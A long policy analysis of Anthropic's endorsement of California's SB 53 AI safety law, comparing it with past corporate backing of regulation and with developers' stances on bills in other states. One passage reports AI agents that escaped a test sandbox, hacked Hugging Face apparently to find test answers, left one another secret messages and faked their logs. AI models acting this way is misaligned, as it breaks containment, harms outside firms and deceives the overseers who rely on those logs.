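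DuPont still opposed going further, and on 4 March 1988 its chairman wrote to senators that the science did not call for dramatic cuts, according to the Greenpeace case study *Du Pont*. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. A company representative told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe don't dispute this but argue that the company had already settled the commercial question in 1986. Years later a DuPont manager was franker, telling MIT Sloan Management Review, for *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle."

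DuPont could not control the process it had helped to start. Governments kept tightening the rules, including in ways the company opposed. This part of the case is the most relevant to the fear that a company's support produces a weak law. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production entirely by 2000. That year Congress also taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, over DuPont's objections. Electronics manufacturers, who bought the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs, switched to cleaning methods that did not need them.

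The commercial motive also persisted. The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours, a later DuPont spinoff, asked the EPA to help ensure a "level playing field" against much smaller makers of natural refrigerants. Anthropic used the same phrase in arguing for SB 53, so the phrase alone is weak evidence of motive.

### Energy companies and carbon limits

U.S. companies have supported climate rules often enough for researchers to look for a pattern. In 2004 the Colorado electricity company Xcel opposed a state requirement to use renewable energy. Voters approved it anyway, and Xcel found that it could comply easily while competitors with older gas plants could not. Three years later Xcel joined the campaign for a stricter requirement.

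In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House modeled the bill on a draft that the oil company BP, the aluminum producer Alcoa and others had published. ExxonMobil and one of Alcoa's main American competitors opposed the bill. It never became law, so nobody can say whether BP's help would have made it work better or worse.

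Xcel's experience fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. With only two companies, simple algebra shows how large the difference in costs must be. Suppose that both sell the same product, and a rule adds *a* to the first company's cost per unit and *b* to its rival's. If α measures demand, and each company chooses its output in response to the other's, the first company's profit is

(α − 2a + b)² ÷ 9

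An increase in the company's own costs hurts it twice as much as an equal increase in its rival's costs helps it. The rule therefore raises the company's profit only if the rival's extra cost per unit, *b*, is more than double its own, *a*. If complying costs the company $1 a unit, it must cost the rival more than $2.

The companies that lobbied on the 2009 bill fit this account. Among 8,216 publicly traded US companies in 276 industries, those with more competitors in areas that relied on coal power or had coal reserves were more likely to both disclose lobbying on the bill and publicly back it. Competitors in those areas would probably have faced higher costs under the bill. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between companies) in the number of competitors in either kind of area went with a probability of support about 70% above its usual level. This estimate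 allows for differences in size, market share and the company's own location, but it is only a correlation, and location is a rough guide to what a rule would cost.

Companies have also defended existing rules for similar reasons. When the EPA moved to loosen its rules on methane leaks and vehicle fuel economy, some of the regulated companies objected. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program offers two explanations besides a desire for stable rules: the companies could comply more cheaply than competitors, and they wanted to look green to customers.

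Public support may also hide private opposition. In 2022 ExxonMobil reported that its lobbying was committed to keeping global warming well below 2°C. A year earlier, one of its lobbyists said on video that the company had fought climate science through "shadow groups" and targeted senators to weaken President Biden's climate proposals.

### What the cases can say about Anthropic

The companies in all of these cases had a commercial interest in the rules they backed. The cases may not be typical, because scholars choose ones that look suspicious or important, and nobody has counted how often a company backs a rule with no prospect of gain. A company's stated reasons can still be true when it stands to gain. DuPont's scientists, for example, believed their findings about ozone, and the company also expected to profit from acting on them.

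DuPont and Philip Morris both backed regulation largely for commercial reasons. The Montreal Protocol still ended a dangerous product, but the tobacco law changed little in its first decade. The design of the rules explains more of this difference than the companies' motives do. The treaty limited a quantity that governments could measure, and they tightened the limit as the evidence grew. The tobacco law depended on an agency choosing to act and then winning in court. SB 53 has no such limit, so campaigners who want a result like the Montreal Protocol's need the legislature to add one.

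None of this reveals what Anthropic intends. McDaniel and Malone could describe Philip Morris's motives because they had its memos, polls and lobbyists' reports, and no comparable collection of Anthropic's papers is public. Its position also differs from those of the earlier companies in ways that make their motives a poor guide:

- Philip Morris was trying to recover from decades of deception about a product known to kill its users. Anthropic had no comparable scandal to escape when it endorsed SB 53.
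- DuPont expected the law to create a market for a more expensive product. SB 53 bans nothing, so it forces no customer to switch, although it may help a company that advertises its safety.
- Xcel gained from a large difference in costs, which SB 53 does not create among the largest developers.
- By 1988 scientists had measured the loss of ozone, and by 2000 the deaths from smoking were beyond dispute. The catastrophes that SB 53 is meant to prevent are mostly forecasts, which makes it harder to tell whether a rule is strict enough, and harder to show that a company which calls it strict enough is wrong.

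## What SB 53 requires beyond what Anthropic already did

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it was already doing the most laborious work the bill required. The law added some confidential reporting to the state and a fine for breaking promises the company had previously been free to break. Neither was a large burden, and events in 2026 suggest that both were lighter than they looked.

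### The duties one by one

The table compares the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as Newsom signed it, with Anthropic's practice when it endorsed the bill.

| Duty | Anthropic in September 2025 | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Had published its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 | A list of topics to cover, public notice of changes, and fines for not following it |
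| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Published system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and risks | Almost nothing, because a system card counts as the report |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Named no equivalent | A confidential summary, normally every three months |
| Report critical safety incidents | Named no equivalent | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
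| Protect whistleblowers | Promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its policy | Rights that an employee can enforce in court |
| Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Had no duty specific to AI | A fine, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |

Anthropic said the law would formalize existing practice and gave two examples, its Responsible Scaling Policy and its system cards. These closely match the first two duties. Every frontier developer's transparency report must give basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company can meet these reporting requirements by including all of this information in a system card.

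The requirement to report to the state was new. A developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, which its own staff and systems sometimes use long before release. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Writing a summary takes little extra work for a company that already assesses these risks. A leak would do more harm, and three business associations warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the reports. The act partly addresses this concern by exempting the summaries from California's public records law and limiting which officials may see them.

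The whistleblower rules go further into a company's daily management. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time already promised protection from retaliation, but only as company policy. SB 53 requires a large developer to give anyone who uses its anonymous channel monthly updates on the investigation, and to share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

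These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of law. Late amendments removed contractors from the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, counts this among the changes that weakened the safeguards critics wanted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that it leaves out auditors and red-teamers, the outside specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

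The act caps the fine for each violation at $1 million but does not explain how to count violations. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 53 minutes, so a single fine would hardly deter it. A lawsuit could still hurt the company, because it would bring bad publicity and might force the company to hand over internal documents.

Together, the new duties would cost Anthropic little. Even if they needed ten full-time employees at $500,000 each, which is probably an overestimate, the total would be $5 million a year. The act also doesn't let the state delay or stop a release. SB 53 therefore ranks low on the two measures that matter most for the weak version of the claim, which are how far a rule goes beyond existing practice and whether it can block or delay a model.

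### What Anthropic argued and what it asked for

Anthropic argued that even this small burden was worth accepting because competition could otherwise weaken voluntary safety work in the future, whereas the law would create a level playing field "where disclosure is mandatory, not optional."

The argument is sound for disclosure, since a rival can no longer save money or avoid embarrassment by publishing nothing. But the law doesn't remove the advantage of taking fewer safety precautions, because a rival that takes few can comply by honestly saying so. Anthropic would then have to hope that customers, employees or legislators read the rival's framework and punish the company. They might, but that possibility is a much weaker restraint than a rule requiring both companies to take the same precautions.

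Anthropic's three requests concerned the computing threshold, the detail of disclosures and regulators' power to update the rules. All three pointed toward a stricter law, which is some evidence that Anthropic did not consider mild disclosure rules enough. But the requests were modest, and Anthropic put little weight on them. The support letter that the Assembly committee printed repeats most of the endorsement but replaces the requests with a remark that no major legislation is perfect.

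### What the September amendments took out

The requests look different in light of the 5 September amendments, which the committee's analysis lists. Those amendments, made three days before the endorsement, removed several provisions that would have made the bill expensive.

| Issue | Before the amendments | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
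| Models covered | Included foundation models below the computing threshold | Only models above it |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Subject to public disclosure | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Certain kinds of safety incident | Reportable even without harm | Reportable only if they cause harm |
| Changing which developers the law covers | The Attorney General could do it by regulation | A state department recommends, and the legislature decides |

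Reports that give a maximum fine of $10 million therefore describe the bill before it changed. That figure was also closer to the fines legislators had proposed in other bills. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, but only if the model caused serious harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Since the bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train, the maximum first penalty would have been more than $10 million for each of them.

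Anthropic's three requests would in effect have restored part of the older bill. Each overlaps with something the amendments had just removed: coverage of foundation models below the threshold, more detailed disclosures, and the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's reach. But Anthropic did not ask for the audits, the higher penalty, or public disclosure of internal-use risks, which were the provisions most likely to burden it. It also praised the bill for putting "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure, although the amendments had just removed the main provision for verification.

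A company that wanted the strictest law it could get might have had good tactical reasons to endorse the bill without complaining publicly about the missing audits. The legislature was about to finish for the year, and a complaint could have given the bill's opponents an excuse to reopen it. But a company that liked the mild version would have behaved the same way, so we can't tell from the endorsement alone which kind of company Anthropic was.

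### Amodei's account of the bargain

In December 2026 Amodei replied on X to a critic who had accused Anthropic of backing weak laws. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, includes a full translation of the reply. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted the strongest SB 53 it could get and had earlier prepared a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to the bill. According to him, Wiener then had to compromise so that at least one large AI company besides Anthropic would support the bill or stay neutral. He added that Anthropic had been clear at the time that SB 53 was only a beginning.

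Critics describe the same events as a defeat. According to Winshell, California traded away safety and liability provisions. Both sides largely agree that companies objected and the bill became weaker, but they still dispute whether the bill had to be weakened so much and whether Anthropic fought for more.

Newsom was probably a bigger obstacle to SB 53 than the legislature. He had vetoed SB 1047 the year before, while the committee approved SB 53 by 10 to 0 even before the September narrowing, and the Senate passed the final version by a wide margin. Wiener later said he had worked hard with the governor to produce a bill "that he would sign." If Newsom would sign only a bill that some large company tolerated, Amodei's account makes sense. Amodei had direct knowledge of the negotiations, and his remark about a beginning matches what Anthropic wrote in 2025.

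Amodei also does not name the other company, describe the stronger draft, or identify which amendments secured the company's neutrality, so readers cannot check his account. Cutting the penalty by 90% might have been essential to the deal, or it might have been an unnecessary concession. He was also defending his own company, 15 months later, against an accusation he had a strong interest in refuting. Every concession made to win over another developer also reduced Anthropic's obligations. If the stronger draft contained audits or larger fines, publishing it would be the best evidence that Anthropic had been willing to accept a stricter law.

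### How far a company can bind itself

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own safety framework. This requirement is the most unusual part of the law and the hardest to evaluate, because the company writes the framework, interprets it and can change it.

The act sets no minimum for what a framework must promise. A company could lawfully promise to halt deployment when a model can help build a biological weapon, or promise only to consider the matter carefully. The company could be fined for breaking the first promise, but proving that it broke the second would be very hard. A developer worried about liability therefore has a reason to write a vague framework.

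A company can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this allows the company to make the change first and announce it up to 30 days later. The act does not require the justification to be a good one, and no official has to approve it.

A rule like this still has some force. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for a particular danger, and finds before a launch that testing would take six weeks. It could skip the test and keep quiet if there were no law. Under SB 53, it must test, risk a fine, or change the promise and explain the change in public. Having to explain may be embarrassing enough to make testing more attractive. But the embarrassment will be slight if competitors have already dropped the same test, which is the situation in which Anthropic feared companies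 would cut back.

Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. The company kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that may exceed or differ from the law's requirements. In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 ensured safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later."

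SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its compliance framework. A promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, so Anthropic can drop it without violating that requirement. A company may sensibly keep two documents so that it can try an ambitious safety practice without risking a fine if the practice proves unworkable. But the most ambitious promises may then be the ones nobody can enforce. SB 53's ban on misleading statements partly addresses this problem because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including a false claim to be following a voluntary policy.

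In 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported the finding. SB 53 was not designed to prevent these changes and did not. This is awkward for Anthropic, which endorsed the law as protection against backsliding. Anthropic had predicted that competition would push developers to weaken their commitments, and by this account it was one of the developers that did. The episode makes its prediction look more accurate and the law look less useful.

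### The first year of compliance

OpenAI faced the first public accusation of a breach within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that this rating triggered special safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

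OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

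Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a breach would be especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is." He meant that a developer has only to adopt a plan of its choice, change it when necessary and be honest about it. This is a fair description of the law, but even such a limited requirement seems to have some value. The same dispute in 2025 would have been about whether OpenAI had kept its word, but in 2026 it was about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the company had to defend its reading of a particular sentence. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The case has yet to establish whether an ambiguous promise is enforceable, which a developer's lawyers will want to know before writing the next framework.

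SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report a much more serious incident, though the company did disclose it. During an internal test of hacking ability between June and July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from the isolated system meant to contain them. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

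Most of the incidents that SB 53 makes reportable involve death, injury or catastrophe, and the hack caused none of these. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The state's answer is less clearly right for this kind of incident, because the research group METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The act excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it, and KQED took the exclusion to cover OpenAI's test. But OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, which is arguably different from testing whether a model deceives its developer. The state could still be right if the deception did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

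Under either reading, a company can comply with the rule without disclosing that an AI system broke into another firm's servers. Anthropic and Meta later publicized incidents in which their own systems gained unauthorized access to outside organizations, and Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those either. The incident-reporting duty has therefore placed very little burden on Anthropic so far. Anthropic went beyond the law by publishing anyway, but it did so after a scandal at a competitor, when silence would have been riskier than usual.

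METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the OpenAI incident as outsiders, but on OpenAI's terms. They could look only at an 18-day period, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its use of outside assessors but gives those assessors no right of access. The audit requirement deleted from the bill in September 2025 would not have taken effect until 2030, so it would not have applied in this case either.

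Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Some of this uncertainty arises because the law keeps internal-use summaries and incident reports confidential. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the OpenAI hack. Wiener told KQED after the hack that he still considered SB 53 strong, but he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Both could be true if SB 53 was the strongest bill Newsom would sign, but the second remark suggests that the compromise gave up something important.

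### Whether the law covers most Claude models

The law may also miss many of Anthropic's own products. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. The models below that figure include some that had advanced the frontier of what AI can do, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

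That is below SB 53's threshold, which applies to the total computing used across all stages of training. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, then improve it through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers. If the first stage used 8 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning used another 3 × 10^25, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would apply, even though neither stage crosses the threshold alone. If Anthropic had been describing only the first stage, many of its models might have been above the threshold.

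Anthropic's figure is apparently the total. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified on X that it includes reinforcement learning and the other later stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The figure and the act's definition therefore seem to measure much the same thing, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 probably fall outside the definition. Some doubt remains because the act does not mention, for example, the computing a developer uses to have one model write training material for another. Counting it could bring some models within the definition.

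Anthropic remains subject to the law, because a single model above the threshold is enough, and "most" implies that at least one Claude model exceeded it. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, pointed out that Anthropic's statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, the company's most powerful model lines, being above the threshold. If they are, the law covers the models most likely to be dangerous but still misses others that were at the frontier when they came out.

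Most of the duties do not apply to a model below the threshold. Anthropic need not publish a transparency report when releasing such a model, apply its compliance framework to the model, or report a critical safety incident involving it, though the act encourages developers to report such incidents voluntarily. The whistleblower rules are broader because they cover "foundation models," the general-purpose models from which developers build products, and set no computing threshold for the model itself. The September amendments widened this gap by excluding foundation models below the threshold from the rest of the law.

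An outsider can't easily tell which models the law covers, either. Developers don't have to disclose in a transparency report how much computing power they used, and McCandlish noted that people usually overestimate the figure for Anthropic's models. If Anthropic released a model without a system card, a watchdog group would not know whether the company had broken the law or the model was exempt.

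Anthropic warned in 2025 that the threshold might miss powerful models, and it later published the figure that showed how large the problem was. A company trying to minimize its obligations would have had little reason to do either, which counts slightly in Anthropic's favor. But the endorsement also committed Anthropic to less than the list of duties suggests, because its promise to publish a system card remained voluntary for most of the models it released in 2026.

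## How the major developers lined up on the same state bills

SB 53 would have placed little burden on any large developer, yet only Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. Since 2024, the same few companies have faced five state bills on catastrophic risk. Their responses help show whether Anthropic's positions were distinctive or the bills were easy for any developer to support.

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
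|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Cautious support after amendments | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed through a trade group | Supported by its head, Elon Musk |
| SB 53, California (signed 2025) | Supported | Lobbied for an alternative, then welcomed the law | Opposed through a trade group | Opposed through a trade group, then welcomed the law | Opposed through a trade group | |
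| RAISE Act, New York (signed 2025) | Criticized an early version, then welcomed the law | Welcomed the law | | | | |
| SB 315, Illinois (signed 2026) | Supported | Supported | Opposed through a trade group | Opposed through a trade group | | |
| Independent evaluations, Massachusetts (pending) | Supports | Opposes | Opposes | | | |

"Through a trade group" means a lobby group the company belongs to opposed the bill, but the company itself took no clear public position before it passed. A blank cell means the company's position is unknown.

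The SB 1047 row rests mainly on what the companies wrote in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta each sent letters against the bill, and Musk endorsed it on X. For SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published a list of registered positions, and Anthropic is the only frontier developer on it. The list also includes two lobby groups registered as "oppose unless amended," which is milder than outright opposition: TechNet, whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the amendments of 5 September.

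In the December 2026 post that 凤凰网科技 translated, Amodei says he spent weeks asking the other companies about their concerns with SB 1047 and then tried to get them to soften their opposition. He thinks this almost worked, but they decided that even the amended bill was too strict. OpenAI's letter supports that last point, because OpenAI sent it after Wiener had accepted many of Anthropic's amendments.

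### OpenAI's letter and the trade groups' case against SB 53

OpenAI opposed SB 53 indirectly. On 12 August 2025 Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote to Governor Newsom about AI regulation without naming the bill. He proposed that California treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. He argued that a patchwork of state rules would burden start-ups and weaken the United States in its competition with China.

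OpenAI had already committed to both the European code and a federal safety agreement. The European code is a reasonable substitute for a state law, since it explains how to meet legal duties that carry fines. But Lehane's proposal would also have let a developer satisfy a binding California rule with a federal agreement, which is not a reasonable substitute because it was voluntary and a company could leave it. Anthropic had a federal agreement too, so it would also have been exempt.

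The final act contains a much narrower version of this idea. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's, but only if they are at least as strict. OpenAI may also have influenced other parts of the bill. KQED's report on Anthropic's endorsement links to a Politico story about Wiener narrowing the bill with apparent input from OpenAI and others. OpenAI is also the obvious candidate for the unnamed company that, by Amodei's account, Wiener had to win over. If so, OpenAI is missing from the list of opponents because of that bargain.

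The trade groups made their case more openly. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet wrote jointly that they shared the bill's goal. Besides the complaints about small developers and leaks that the previous sections covered, they raised four main objections:

- *Modified models.* Other companies often adapt a model after its release. The groups wanted the bill to state that the original developer was not responsible for what unaffiliated companies did to it.
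- *Penalties.* A company might face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. The groups asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty.
- *Incident reports.* A developer might not know all the facts within 15 days.
- *Whistleblowers.* California law already protected employees who report illegal conduct, so a special rule for one industry could cause confusion.

The objection about modified models is the most serious, especially for a company like Meta that has let anyone download and alter its models. The others are weaker. The act ties fines to the severity of the violation and lets developers amend incident reports. Existing whistleblower law mostly covers illegal acts, but a company could create a catastrophic danger without breaking any law. That is why the governor's working group suggested broader protection.

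None of these objections is to disclosure itself. This is consistent with the earlier finding that SB 53 mostly codified what large developers were already doing, and it helps explain how quickly companies changed their tone. Once Newsom had signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a path toward harmonization with the federal government. Meta, which had left most of the opposition to its trade groups, called the law a positive step toward balanced regulation. A company gives up nothing by welcoming a law after it is signed, so these statements are weaker evidence of support for binding rules than Anthropic's endorsement, even though that came only in the final week.

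### New York's RAISE Act

Anthropic was less supportive in New York. When the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the company had not taken a position, but criticized the bill as too broad and warned that its large fines could endanger smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the State Assembly, replied that the bill did not apply to small companies. Clark's warning resembled the usual argument against regulation. Three months later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which had much lower fines.

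New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Two sources agree that the law requires no recurring audit but disagree on whether it requires one at all. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the audit requirement disappeared during months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) says New York kept a single audit, due when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply.

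Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke well of New York's final law while asking Congress to act, so the New York case provides little evidence of a difference between them.

### What the Illinois and Massachusetts texts add

Illinois and Massachusetts started from SB 53 and added outside checks. Illinois requires an auditor to find out whether a company kept its promises. Massachusetts would also require an evaluator to judge how dangerous the company's models are.

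| | SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit of compliance | None | Every year, from 2028 | Every year |
| Outside evaluation of the models' risks | None | None | At least every 120 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million |
| State power to stop a release | None | None | None |

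Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test each model's knowledge of biological weapons with a particular set of questions. An Illinois auditor would confirm that the company had asked the questions, while a Massachusetts evaluator could report that they were too easy to reveal anything. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the Illinois bill, acknowledged to Dougherty when the governor signed it that a company could do everything it had promised and still release something risky.

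Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the state's law.

The Massachusetts provisions are much more detailed. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment by Senator Rush, would require each large developer to publish a risk report and renew it at least every 180 days. The report would cover the developer's released models and any internal models that are materially more capable than those. It would have to give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk.

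An outside evaluator would then test that conclusion, with access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted documents. The developer would have to give reasonable answers to the evaluator's questions. The evaluator would also consider how far the models could automate AI research, and whether that made other risks harder to control. Within 30 days of delivering its findings, the evaluator would publish a version of them stating whether it disagreed with the developer. The developer could pay the evaluator, but the payment could not depend on the result.

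This would cost more than anything in SB 53. A 120-day limit means at least three evaluations a year. If each cost $5 million (an illustrative figure), three would cost $15 million, or 0.15% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion. A public report by someone with inside access, finding that the company's safety claims were wrong, would do more serious harm to the company.

### Anthropic's part in Illinois

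In his December post, Amodei claimed that Anthropic played a key role in producing the country's strongest state law, meaning Illinois's. He is right about the law's strength, since no other state requires annual audits of frontier developers. His claim about Anthropic's role is harder to confirm.

*Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) describes two long hearings in April followed by private talks with companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both hired lobbyists in the state capital. Anthropic supported a stricter House bill that also required companies to have child protection plans for their chatbots. Senator Mary Edly-Allen had sponsored a Senate version of that bill but switched to SB 315 because of what she called "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the negotiations. Moore does not report whose red lines they were. Anthropic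 and OpenAI both backed SB 315.

Capitol News Illinois reported that later amendments to the bill addressed concerns from Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who could perform an audit, what it should include and how to protect companies' confidential information. Legislators also pushed back the effective date from 2027 to 2028, though the final law takes effect in 2027 and only the audits wait until 2028. Better-defined audits are easier to enforce, but the confidentiality protections and extra time also suited the companies.

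The most important decision was to keep the audit requirement, which California and New York had both weakened or dropped. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said legislators had looked into whether anyone could do the audits and concluded that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could. The reason he gave had nothing to do with Anthropic's influence.

OpenAI can make a similar claim. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could lead the way with aligned rules, and its vice president Ann O'Leary publicly supported SB 315 in May. The bill then passed the House unanimously, with only five votes against it in the Senate. Given those margins, neither company's support is likely to have decided the final vote. Anthropic may still have mattered earlier, by making an audit seem acceptable to the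 industry or by helping to persuade OpenAI to support the bill. But the legislators' accounts do not establish this, and they give at least as much reason to credit the sponsors and the Secure AI Project.

A second Illinois bill, SB 3444, divided the companies more clearly. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill, under which frontier developers would not be liable for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This would include cases where AI helped someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic opposed the bill, and Cesar Fernandez, its head of US state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability."

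The bill Anthropic opposed would have protected it too. A company that cared only about profit would normally want that protection, unless it expected its rivals to cause the disasters or valued the publicity more. Anthropic's opposition is therefore better evidence of sincerity than its support for SB 53. The episode also suggests that OpenAI's interest in state regulation in spring 2026 did not extend to paying for the worst harms.

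### The split over Massachusetts

The Massachusetts proposal shows the difference between the companies most clearly, because Anthropic supports it while OpenAI and Google oppose it. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. According to *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, Anthropic supports it because the industry should not grade its own safety.

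According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the technology news site The Information, OpenAI wrote to legislators on 18 and 19 August asking Massachusetts to copy Illinois's annual audit. OpenAI later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and told Ryan that the Massachusetts evaluations would be more like taking the engine apart and putting it back together several times a year.

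OpenAI's most specific warning was that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the same risks legislators feared. The amendment does not require such a delay. A developer must have its models evaluated on a schedule, but it can release a new one before the results are in, and the state cannot use the findings to halt development. Evaluations could still slow a release by taking up the time of the staff who prepare it. They could also uncover a problem that makes the company hesitate, which would be a reason to have them.

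Anthropic backed a stricter check on itself and its competitors, even though it had supported the Illinois law and could easily have argued, like OpenAI, that one standard was enough. Of the motives that economic theory offers, this choice fits a wish to bind all developers together better than a wish to head off strict rules with mild ones.

One reason for caution is that the proposal would probably be less work for Anthropic than for some of its competitors. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage, and let the research group METR review it. A law that requires risk reports and outside reviews would force rivals to catch up. But Anthropic's past reviews were voluntary, and the law would take away its freedom to stop them or to limit what a reviewer may examine.

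Second, the proposal may never become law. It is part of a large economic development bill, and the House version has no AI provisions, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). A committee from both chambers has been trying to reconcile the versions since 30 July and has until 5 January 2027. Governor Maura Healey left the AI rules out of her original proposal, and she can veto individual sections, according to MAPC's *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary* (2026). Endorsing a bill is less risky for a developer when the bill could fail in several ways. But the Senate has already passed the proposal, so it has some chance of becoming law, and Anthropic has kept lobbying for it.

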